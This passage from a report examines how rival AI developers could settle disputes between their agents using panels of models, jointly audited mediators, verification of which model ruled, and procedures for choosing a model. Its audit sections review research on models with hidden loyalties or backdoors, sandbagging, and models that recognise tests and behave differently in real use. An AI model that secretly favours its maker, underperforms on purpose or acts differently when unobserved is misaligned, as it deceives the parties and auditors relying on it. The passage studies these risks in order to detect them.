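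*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) used four judges to grade summaries and code. The correlation between a judge's scores and a reference measure of quality ranged from −0.04 for the worst judge to 0.31 for the best, and was 0.24 for the average of all four judges' scores. The panel tracked quality less well than the best judge, but using it avoided the risk of picking the worst.

### Shared mistakes and one-sided mistakes

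A shared mistake makes a panel less accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make it less neutral. If every model on the panel misreads a clause about late delivery, the mistake hurts whichever side relies on that clause. Over many disputes, that should be a Claude user about as often as a GPT user. Equal and opposite leanings in the party models still cancel. If shared mistakes are equally likely to help either side, swapping the two sides changes nothing, so each must win half the close cases.

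A panel is less neutral when its models' shared mistakes favour one role and the two developers' agents tend to play different roles. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictory. A panel that too often finds that a delivery contradicts a promise favours buyers. If most buyers use Claude agents and most sellers use GPT agents, it also favours Claude's customers, whoever built the models on the panel.

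Voting can amplify a leaning that all the members share. If three independent models each lean 4 points towards the buyer, their majority vote leans 6 points, because the majority overrides a dissenting vote. With nine such models, the vote leans almost 10 points. A panel of outside models that all learned from Claude's outputs could therefore favour Claude agents more strongly than any of its members does. Party models don't cause this problem as long as they lean in opposite directions.

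Pombal and colleagues tested whether a committee reduces favouritism. In their code experiment, five large models, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families, voted on each test. The committee was 4.2 times as likely to miss a failure in GPT-5's code as in code from unrelated models, compared with 20 times for GPT-5 judging alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the simpler instructions, none of the individual reductions was statistically significant.

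GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two other models must also pass the failing code to produce the remaining bias. They probably do so partly because GPT-5's errors are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues found that judges agreed more often than chance even on tests that every model's code had failed, which means they were making the same mistakes.

The committee was also less likely to miss errors in Gemma's and Llama's code than in unrelated models' code, with ratios of 0.4 and 0.5. A mixed panel might therefore disadvantage a user whose Gemma agent faces a GPT-5 agent, even if the panel isn't biased towards GPT, because it would catch more of the weaker agent's errors and fewer of the stronger agent's. Adding more developers' models won't fix this unless some of them are better at finding subtle mistakes.

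Pombal and colleagues suggest that the quality of a committee's members matters more than the number of model families they come from. Their regression can't establish this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual biases, and a committee's vote can be much less biased than its members.

### Does mixing families matter more than size?

Apartsin and Aperstein claim that the variety of developers on a panel matters more than its size, but their experiment shows only that poor judges can make a panel less reliable. They started with the two judges that agreed most and added others in order of agreement. A standard measure of the panel's reliability fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.45 with three and 0.40 with four. But the four-judge panel included two very small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The experiment also didn't compare a panel from one developer with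 an equally capable mixed panel.

Apartsin and Aperstein's best evidence that bias cancels concerns the length of answers. One judge penalised long answers (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), another rewarded them (0.23), and the correlation for the whole panel was 0.01. They attribute the cancellation to the opposite directions of these biases, not to the different developers as such, which fits the three-member calculation. If models from two developers both reward long answers, their biases won't cancel, and a long-winded agent would benefit from both.

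The study also measured whether GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers more than the other judges on its panel did. The effect was +0.04 on clinical questions and −0.04 on both legal and drug-interaction questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. There was little favouritism to cancel, so this is weak evidence that the panel cancelled it.

As a safeguard, Apartsin and Aperstein can exclude every judge from the same family as the model it is grading. This exclusion changed scores by at most 0.016 and left all their rankings unchanged. The equivalent in a dispute is to exclude both parties' models and use three outside models. This removes each developer's most obvious way to tilt the result, but it also removes the two panel members whose biases point in opposite directions. It works well if the outside models' biases are small or mixed, but badly if those models share a lineage.

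Another of their methods gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. It coped with six judges that answered at random, because random answers don't form a consensus. It failed when five judges with the same systematic error outnumbered four good ones, because it treated the five as reliable and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that judges from different families are unlikely to form such a bloc, but Kohli's results make this argument much less reassuring. Two rivals shouldn't use agreement as a measure of reliability unless they have checked it against cases with known answers.

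Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs on which all nine models agreed, but on only 63.1% of the rest. The sides could therefore accept unanimous rulings and send split ones to a person, although some unanimous rulings would still be wrong, as about one in eleven were in Kohli's data.

### Reviewing another model's draft

Models from different developers can also work in sequence, with one drafting a ruling and another reviewing it. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on multiple-choice questions containing a misleading hint, such as a claim that leading experts recommend a wrong answer. An agent in a dispute could easily add similar claims to its messages.

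Qwen2.5-72B alone correctly answered 66.5% of the questions that included an expert hint. When GPT-4o reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer, accuracy rose to 82.8%. When Qwen2.5-72B instead reviewed the work of a smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 74.0%. GPT-4o, the reviewer from a different model family, did better on three of the four kinds of hint. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two chains began with different models.

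Reading another model's draft can also mislead the reviewer. When the hint was that most people had chosen a particular answer, Kimi K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time alone but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. No reviewer was best against every kind of hint, and GPT-4o was among the weakest when the hint was the user's own opinion. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT and Qwen models behaved about as similarly as models from the same family, so using models from several developers doesn't guarantee different points of view.

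Two rivals that want a panel should therefore have each model vote before it sees the others' reasoning. They can compare the reasons afterwards and treat a change of vote as a sign that the case was close.

Grok, ChatGPT and Claude were the jurors in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, according to UNC Hussman's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. They deliberated together, and although Grok began by calling itself "torn", all three settled on "not guilty", as UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* reports. In the real case the trial was based on, a human judge convicted the defendant and an appeals court upheld the conviction. One trial can't settle which verdict was right, but this one shows that models from three developers can agree on a verdict that differs from that of human courts.

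### Internet Court and Circle's plan

Internet Court is the clearest example of a panel for disputes between agents. Under the March 2026 test version of its instructions for agents, *internetcourt* (2026), one agent writes a claim such as "the deliverable meets the agreed specification", along with guidelines for judging it and rules on evidence, and places money in escrow. The other agent accepts the agreement. If the two later propose different outcomes, either can raise a dispute. Both then submit written evidence, and a jury of AI models decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

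The jury can also return "undetermined", in which case the money goes to the agent that created the agreement. This default favours one side in uncertain cases even if every model on the jury is neutral. The default matters more under the sample guidelines, which direct the jury to lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous.

The jury comes from GenLayer, a blockchain network whose computers, called validators, each run a language model. The Sociable reports that the July launch also linked Internet Court to two other dispute services, UMA and Kleros. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes Kleros as using randomly selected panels of crowdsourced jurors.

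GenLayer's documents do not require the deciding models to come from different developers. GenLayer describes its validators as each connected to a different language model, but *Run a Validator* leaves the choice to each operator. *GenVM Configuration*, the June 2026 guide, recommends models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as cheaper open-weight ones, and operators can switch between them. The Internet Court agreement has fields for the claim, the evidence and the money, but none for choosing the models.

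A case starts with a jury of five randomly chosen validators. If 40% of all validators ran GPT models and each validator was equally likely to serve, GPT models would hold a majority on 32% of these juries. A Claude user in a dispute with a GPT user could then face a jury with three GPT models and no Claude model.

The financial incentives may also reduce the variety of models. Validators earn rewards for voting with the eventual majority and can lose money for dissenting, so an operator who thinks most others use a particular model has a reason to use it too.

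Neither side can check the panel's mix of models in advance. GenLayer hides which model handles a request because an attacker who doesn't know the model will find it harder to write text that manipulates it. This precaution is sensible, but it also hides favouritism. Figure skating faced the same trade-off when its governing body responded to vote-trading scandals by concealing which judge had given which mark. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reforms. GenLayer could keep the models' identities secret until the ruling and publish them afterwards.

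A side that dislikes the verdict can appeal to a larger jury. Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* says a dispute can reach up to 1,500 validators. At the correlation Kohli measured, 1,500 models would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes, compared with about 2 from the original five.

Copies of one model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, even if each copy uses its own random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In a blog post on GenLayer's design, *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, jmlago (2025) argues that validators running the same model vote independently if their seeds differ. Their votes are independent within a single case, like repeated tosses of a loaded coin, but accuracy depends on the errors they share across cases.

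Adding more copies of a model also makes its bias more likely to decide the outcome. If a model finds for the seller in 54% of its runs on a particular case, a jury of 1,001 copies finds for the seller more than 99% of the time. jmlago accepts that such a jury can settle on a biased answer, and suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor. Kohli didn't test roles, so it's unclear how much they would help.

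Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, has a less developed plan. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a project for its Arc blockchain in which AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human ones to decide whether to release payment for disputed work. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reported in October 2026 that Allaire hadn't presented it as an available service. The reported plan includes no rule about which developers' models would serve.

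Adding people could help more than adding another developer's model. A human arbitrator sitting with two party models would replace the third model in the calculation and decide every case on which the two models disagree. People's errors seem to overlap less with one another than models' errors do, but Kohli does not settle whether a mixed panel of people and models would do better.

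## Can rivals jointly audit one model and then trust it?

Two rivals that would rather not run several models on every case can jointly audit one model and let it rule alone. The audit can measure ordinary favouritism well and cheaply, but it is much weaker against a loyalty that a developer has hidden in the model, because no method yet finds one reliably.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI consider using a Claude model to mediate between their agents. They first agree on what counts as favouritism, then test the model for it and inspect the model for anything the tests might miss. If the results satisfy them, they certify that version, check that it is the one actually mediating, and repeat the audit after each update.

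### Agreeing on what counts as favouritism

If Claude agents win 60% of their cases before the Claude mediator, Anthropic can say that its agents argue better, and OpenAI can say that the mediator is biased. Both could be partly right, so the companies need to agree on a definition of bias before either sees a result.

The rivals can adapt the same-family lift by comparing how often the Claude mediator rules for Claude agents with how often a reference group of judges does on the same case files. The group should exclude GPT models, because their bias toward GPT agents would make the Claude mediator look more biased than it is.

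The companies also need a limit on how far the mediator can favour one side. In the earlier dispute over 100 credits, each side could tolerate a tilt of up to 10 credits, but OpenAI would reasonably ask for a lower limit, perhaps 5. The limit should apply separately to each kind of dispute, since favouritism varies between tasks.

The companies should separately test whether the model favours buyers or sellers, using disputes whose right answers they already know, because one company's agents may mostly buy or mostly sell.

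### Running each dispute twice

To test the mediator, the companies write a set of realistic disputes, each with a contract, a delivery log and private instructions for a buyer and a seller. They run each dispute once with a Claude agent acting for the buyer and a GPT agent for the seller, then again with the roles swapped. A mediator that responds only to the facts will rule for the buyer both times or for the seller both times. If the ruling changes, the same agent has won in both roles. If the mediator favours neither agent and the two are equally skilled, each should win about half of these changed cases.

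Say the buyer wins 52.5% of the time with a Claude agent and 47.5% with a GPT agent. That is a gap of 5 points but a tilt of only 2.5, because the mediator's leaning raises one figure and lowers the other. If the companies used different disputes for the two arrangements, they would need about this many in each group to detect the gap:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single ruling in a close case.

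Running the same disputes both ways usually takes fewer disputes than using a different set each way, because clear cases get the same ruling both times and add no noise. If the ruling changes in a share *s* of the disputes, the companies need roughly 7.84 × *s* / gap² disputes.

| Share of disputes in which the ruling changes | Disputes needed to detect a tilt of 2.5 points | Disputes needed to detect a tilt of 5 points |
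|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 | 390 |
| 20% | 630 | 160 |
| 10% | 310 | 80 |

If the two rulings agree only 50% of the time, they match no more often than two coin tosses, and pairing saves nothing. The small judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment were this inconsistent when the order of the answers changed, so the mediator should read every file in both orders.

Computing costs are hardly an obstacle. Reading 630 dispute files twice each, at 50,000 tokens per file, would cost about $110 at DeepSeek's list price for V4 Pro. A leading closed model would cost more, but writing 630 believable disputes would probably cost even more than that.

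The model should be certified only if the whole margin of error around its measured tilt lies within the limit. If failing to detect a tilt were enough, almost any mediator would pass a small test. With 630 disputes and 20% of rulings changed, the margin is about 1.7 points either way, so the measured tilt would have to be below 3.3 points to meet a limit of 5. Subtracting the reference group's results adds some noise, so the companies would need somewhat more disputes.

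Each company should write half of the disputes. OpenAI should keep its half secret until Anthropic has frozen the model, since Anthropic could otherwise train the model to pass. If the model runs on Anthropic's servers, OpenAI should also use each dispute in only one audit.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's later rulings only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and recent models are getting better at telling the two apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which UK AISI asked Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognised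 a test just because it doesn't mention one.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study of how well nine frontier models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had an internal signal distinguishing tests from real use.

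A model that recognises a test may still rule as it would in a real case. A preference for familiar text is probably a habit, so the model should show it in tests too. The danger is a model that favours its maker only when it thinks the case is real.

Tests of a mediator are easier to disguise than most safety tests, because the mediator reads a file and rules on it in both tests and real disputes. The companies could use old disputes between their customers, with the names changed, and keep mixing test cases in with live ones after the mediator starts work.

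### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. A mediator with such a loyalty might rule fairly in 99 small disputes and favour its developer in one very large one. Role-swap tests could easily miss this because they average over many cases.

Something similar can happen unintentionally. In 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering contentious questions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that this was an unintended result of the model knowing where it came from.

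To find out how well inspection works, researchers plant a hidden aim in a model and ask auditors to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data.

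Later results are less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and not to confess them. An AI investigator then made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read a model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools. On the models hardest to audit, even the questioning tools helped little.

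*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59% on the same models, using a small trained add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The add-on described a hidden behaviour in only 8% to 10% of its answers when the behaviour was already present in the model used to train the add-on, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour came later. OpenAI would therefore want a copy of the Claude model from before any training it suspects, and Anthropic might well refuse to provide one.

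*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a newer method that worked on all seven AuditBench models in its test. But the researchers chose those seven from thirteen because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour under the right prompts. A model with a subtle loyalty might not have passed that screening.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the experiment closest to OpenAI's worry, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained Qwen models to favour one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only converse with the models and didn't know which politician to ask about never detected the loyalty. When they did know, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

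Rival developers would at least know whom to suspect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise treats a specific beneficiary as a starting point for defenders. If each attempt to expose a secret loyalty had a 10% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. However, Lamerton and Roger could recognise a success because they had planted the loyalty themselves, whereas real auditors would have to decide whether one odd answer was evidence of a secret loyalty.

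Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. OpenAI should therefore ask to have the data examined as well as the model. Anthropic would probably resist the data check more strongly.

An auditor can also find a loyalty that isn't there. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a Llama model that nobody had tampered with. The auditor correctly cleared the model in only 8% to 53% of attempts, depending on the instructions given to the model. Its false alarms were usually about something vague, such as a goal of keeping users engaged. With error rates like these, OpenAI or Anthropic could in good faith reject a fair mediator or dismiss a true alarm.

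There are reasons to be cautious about even the better detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately perform below their ability, as a disloyal mediator could by overlooking flaws in one side's case. Shenoy and colleagues note that none of the ten detection methods in that game reliably identified the underperforming models. All of these experiments also used planted behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

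Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain simple kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no practical inspection would find, even with access to all the parameters and training data. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it means that a clean inspection isn't a guarantee, even when open weights make inspection easier.

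Anthropic would gain if Claude were secretly loyal to it, so a clean audit of a Claude model leaves more doubt than a clean audit of a model whose developer has no agent in the dispute. OpenAI should therefore consider the developer's motive as well as the audit's findings.

### Certifying one version

The certificate should identify exactly what the companies tested. It needs a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, the full text of its instructions, the software settings, the kinds of dispute tested, the measured bias with its margin of error, and an expiry date.

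Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's staff examine Claude's parameters, so an outside examiner would probably inspect them instead. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

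Both companies had also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

In a joint audit, the examiner should send both companies the same results at the same time. Anthropic should be able to remove technical details from the results, but never a measured bias or an unexplained finding. The companies should share the fee so that the examiner doesn't depend on one of them for its income.

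Stan describes a proposal to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once. That would protect secrets, but it might rule out the people whom both companies already know and trust.

A competent examiner can still be unacceptable to one side. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. A standards body might have broader support. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. That body could also test mediators, although a smaller developer might not trust one set up by its three largest rivals.

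### Checking which model ruled

The certificate is useful only if the certified model is the one that decides the case. A developer might switch to a cheaper version, or quietly use a more favourable one for an important dispute. Either side can rerun the case to check the result if a neutral host runs an open-weight mediator, but when a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the rival sees only its output.

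Statistical tests compare the text a provider returns with what the certified model would be likely to write. These tests need few resources, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider, because the provider can use the certified model whenever it suspects a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that needs only the returned text and a copy of the certified model. It treats occasional swaps as the hard case, and these are the swaps a rival developer has to worry about.

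Secure hardware is the most practical choice today. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they loaded, which the rival can compare with the certificate. In simulations for *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a design based on Nvidia's H100 chips kept 99% of normal throughput and added about $0.07 per query. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the H100's guarantee doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that owns the machine can open it, so a neutral host should keep it.

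A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer commits to a fingerprint of the model, then attaches to each ruling a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the model's parameters.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving each pass separately for a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

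Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. One handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute, but only for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a speed that would make proofs practical for many disputes. But noze found that, as of August 12, 2026, outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks.

A mediator could avoid much of this computation by giving its verdict as a single word, because the proof would only have to cover one pass through the model. With a small model and a short file, the proof would take minutes, and most disputes can wait that long. However, it wouldn't show that the same model had written the reasoning that preceded the verdict.

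Checking only a sample of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while a lighter check took milliseconds. *VeriLLM* (2025) has verifiers rerun randomly chosen parts of the computation, which takes about 1% of the computation of the original run and requires only one honest verifier. For a closed model, the examiner could hold a copy of the parameters and act as the verifier.

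None of these checks shows that a ruling was fair. They only tie it to the model that the companies tested.

### After an update

The simplest way to deal with updates is for the developer to keep the certified version running unchanged for a fixed term. Anthropic and OpenAI would still update their agents, though. A new GPT agent might write more like Claude than the old one did, or less, and this could change the mediator's bias even though the mediator hadn't changed. The companies should therefore repeat the role-swap test when either agent changes substantially.

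If the mediator itself changes, the companies can run the old and new versions on the same files. If the two versions differ on 3% of 1,260 rulings, for example, people can read all of the roughly 38 cases. The companies also need to test the new version on new disputes, because the developer may have seen the old ones, and to inspect the data used in the update.

### What rival developers have tried

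In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, after both companies had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. It examined how the models handled conflicting instructions and attempts to bypass safeguards, and whether they made false statements or schemed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for misuse.

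Neither company published a test of whether a model favoured its maker, so the exercise is weak evidence of how their models would mediate. It does show that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company had more access to its own models and knew them better. OpenAI also found that errors by its automated grader had made Claude look worse in one scenario. A joint audit that used a GPT model to grade a Claude mediator would reintroduce the bias it was supposed to measure.

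In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a second exchange, a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

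Ehsan suggests some likely obstacles to joint audits. Testing reveals a model's weaknesses to a rival and gives the rival material for distillation. A written warning also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem.

Rivals should find it easier to agree on an audit of a mediator than on a safety audit, because checking rulings for favouritism reveals little about how to defeat the model's safeguards. A test with 1,260 rulings also exposes very little training material compared with the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's distillation complaint. Evidence of favouritism would embarrass the model's developer, but would be much less dangerous to it than evidence of a safety flaw.

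### Equipment that both sides design

Arms control offers a way to examine something that its owner must keep secret. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the owner can't reveal the warhead's design. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked together on a device for this, called an information barrier. It measures radiation from the container and shows only whether the result meets an agreed standard.

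The owner must be sure that such a device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that it isn't rigged. Designing it together from simple parts helps with both. If the partners build several identical units, the inspector can also pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

Anthropic and OpenAI could do something similar with a testing program whose code both companies had read and approved. They would run it on a sealed machine that held Claude's parameters, and the machine would report only the measured tilt and any agreed warning signs it found. OpenAI would learn more than it could through chat access, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal the parameters.

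Joint design works for a radiation detector because engineers can understand every part of it. Nobody can understand a large language model that thoroughly, so joint design is better suited to making the test trustworthy than to making the mediator trustworthy.

### Building the mediator together

The companies could still build the mediator jointly instead of auditing a model that one of them made. The cheapest way would be to take an open-weight model and train it further on disputes with agreed rulings, with each company supplying half of the disputes. Both would see all the added training data, and training data is where Lamerton and Roger's monitor had the most success. They could also jointly generate the random numbers used in training, through the same exchange of fingerprints that lets rivals toss a fair coin.

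Each company could demand proof that the training followed the plan. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one training step in roughly two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, when training changes only a small add-on. Proving a 500-step run would take between 17 and 35 hours. That is practical, but the proof covers only the training of the add-on. The original model could still have a bias or a hidden loyalty, so the companies would also have to audit it.

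A mediator built this way would probably be less capable than either company's best model, since neither company is likely to contribute that model. This may not matter much in simple disputes.

Cooperation between large competitors also carries legal risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under US antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. An agreement to build a shared tool for settling disputes is very different, but the companies' lawyers would want to make sure it didn't fix prices or shut out other developers.

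Other developers would have good reason to watch a jointly built mediator closely. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could raise barriers to entry without making anyone much safer. The mediator might treat Claude and GPT agents equally and still favour both over a newcomer's agent, because its makers would have tested it only on their own agents. The newcomer would need to run the role-swap test with its own agent before the mediator ruled on any dispute involving it.

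## How can two rivals pick one model from a list?

Several models may pass a joint audit, and the two sides then have to choose one. The choice matters even if none of the models favours its maker, because models also differ in how much proof they require and how they interpret an unclear contract.

### Models that lean towards one role

Three members of Kleros, a dispute-resolution company, measured such differences on 99 real disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers over problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. They gave each model the same instructions and decision rules that Kleros's human jurors had used, and described the results on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog.

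ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to the human jurors'. The team then ran the same cases through its next version, Claude Opus 4.8. Eleven rulings changed, ten of them in the company's favour, so customers won only 5 cases. Chance is unlikely to explain this shift. Rerunning an unchanged model would also flip some rulings, but about equally in both directions, so a split as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time.

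Opus 4.8 was stricter than Opus 4.7 about the burden of proof, though a lawyer could defend either approach. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 found for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

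Neither side in these disputes was an AI developer, so favouritism towards a model's own developer can't explain the results. ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 still differed by 11 percentage points, even though both ruled for the company in at least 82 of the 99 cases. The grading experiments suggested a similar gap, about 10 points, between two rivals' own models in close cases.

The Kleros team concludes that parties should use panels of several models. The team consists of the company's founder, its research director and a member of its supervisory board, and they have an interest in that conclusion because Kleros's business is built on panels of jurors. However, they published the data, and the counts don't depend on the recommendation. A more serious limitation is that all the cases came from one company.

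Rival developers will care about such leanings if, as in the panel example, Claude agents mostly buy and GPT agents mostly sell. A model that requires strict proof then helps OpenAI's customers, because buyers often have to show that a delivery was faulty. OpenAI could argue for that model as more rigorous, and Anthropic for a more lenient one as fairer. They can still choose a model with a leaning if both sides know about it, since one side can then compensate the other.

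Better drafting can remove part of the disagreement. Opus 4.8 differed from its predecessor mainly on who had to prove what and who should lose when a term was ambiguous. A contract can settle both points in advance.

### Fixing the version

If Lemon's contract had named only "Claude", the update from 4.7 to 4.8 would have cut its customers' wins by almost two-thirds without anyone agreeing to a change. The contract should therefore specify the exact version, instructions and settings.

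The agreement also needs a rule for replacing the named version, because the developer of a closed model may withdraw it. The sides should agree on this rule before a successor appears, because afterwards both can run the successor on old cases, and whichever side would lose by the change will refuse it. One workable rule is to keep the named version as long as it is available, then move to an agreed reserve model unless both sides accept the successor. With an open-weight model, the sides can keep a copy.

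### Three ways to choose from five models

In this invented example, a buyer with a Claude agent and a seller with a GPT agent each rank a list of five outside models as follows.

| Rank | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini | Qwen |
| 2 | Ergo | Kimi |
| 3 | Kimi | Gemini |
| 4 | Olmo | Ergo |
| 5 | Qwen | Olmo |

Many arbitration agencies use *veto and ranking*. Each side strikes two names without seeing the other's choices and ranks the remaining three. Among the models that neither side struck, the one with the lowest total rank wins, and a lottery breaks ties. If both sides answer honestly, the buyer strikes Olmo and Qwen, and the seller strikes Ergo and Olmo. That leaves Gemini, with a total of 1 + 3 = 4, and Kimi, with 3 + 2 = 5, so Gemini wins.

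The seller can do better by leaving Olmo for the buyer to strike and striking Gemini and Ergo itself. Only Kimi then remains, so the seller gets its second choice instead of its third. But the buyer may try the same thing. If it leaves Olmo to the seller and strikes Kimi and Qwen, only Olmo remains, which both sides like less than Gemini, Ergo or Kimi.

Under *alternate striking*, the sides take turns removing one model until one is left. If the buyer starts and each side always removes its least favourite, they strike Qwen, Olmo, Kimi and Ergo in that order, leaving Gemini. Gemini also wins if the seller starts, or if both sides plan all their moves ahead.

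Under *shortlisting*, one side names three models and the other picks one of them. Of the seller's top three models (Qwen, Kimi and Gemini), the buyer likes Gemini best. If the buyer names the shortlist, it therefore lists Gemini with the seller's two least favourite models, Ergo and Olmo, and the seller picks Gemini. If the seller names the shortlist, by the same reasoning it lists Kimi, Olmo and Qwen, and the buyer picks Kimi. Naming the shortlist is an advantage here, so the sides should toss a coin to decide who does it.

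Approval voting, which CoopEval used for choosing mediators, is simpler, but with only two voters it can easily end in a tie.

### How well the procedures work

A good procedure should give each side at least its middle choice, and no other candidate should be better for both sides. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) prove that no procedure in which both sides choose simultaneously can guarantee both conditions for every pair of rankings. Shortlisting does guarantee them if each side knows the other's ranking and both play well. Any other two-step procedure with the same guarantee must lead to the same choices.

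De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight then tested veto and ranking against shortlisting on 158 students, who chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Under veto and ranking, only 26% to 50% of the students answered honestly, depending on how the two rankings conflicted. The 2012 version of their paper adds results for alternate striking and alternating offers. In alternating offers, the sides take turns proposing a candidate and drop any that the other rejects. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that failed at least one of the two conditions.

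| How the rankings conflict | Veto and ranking | Alternate striking | Alternating offers | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
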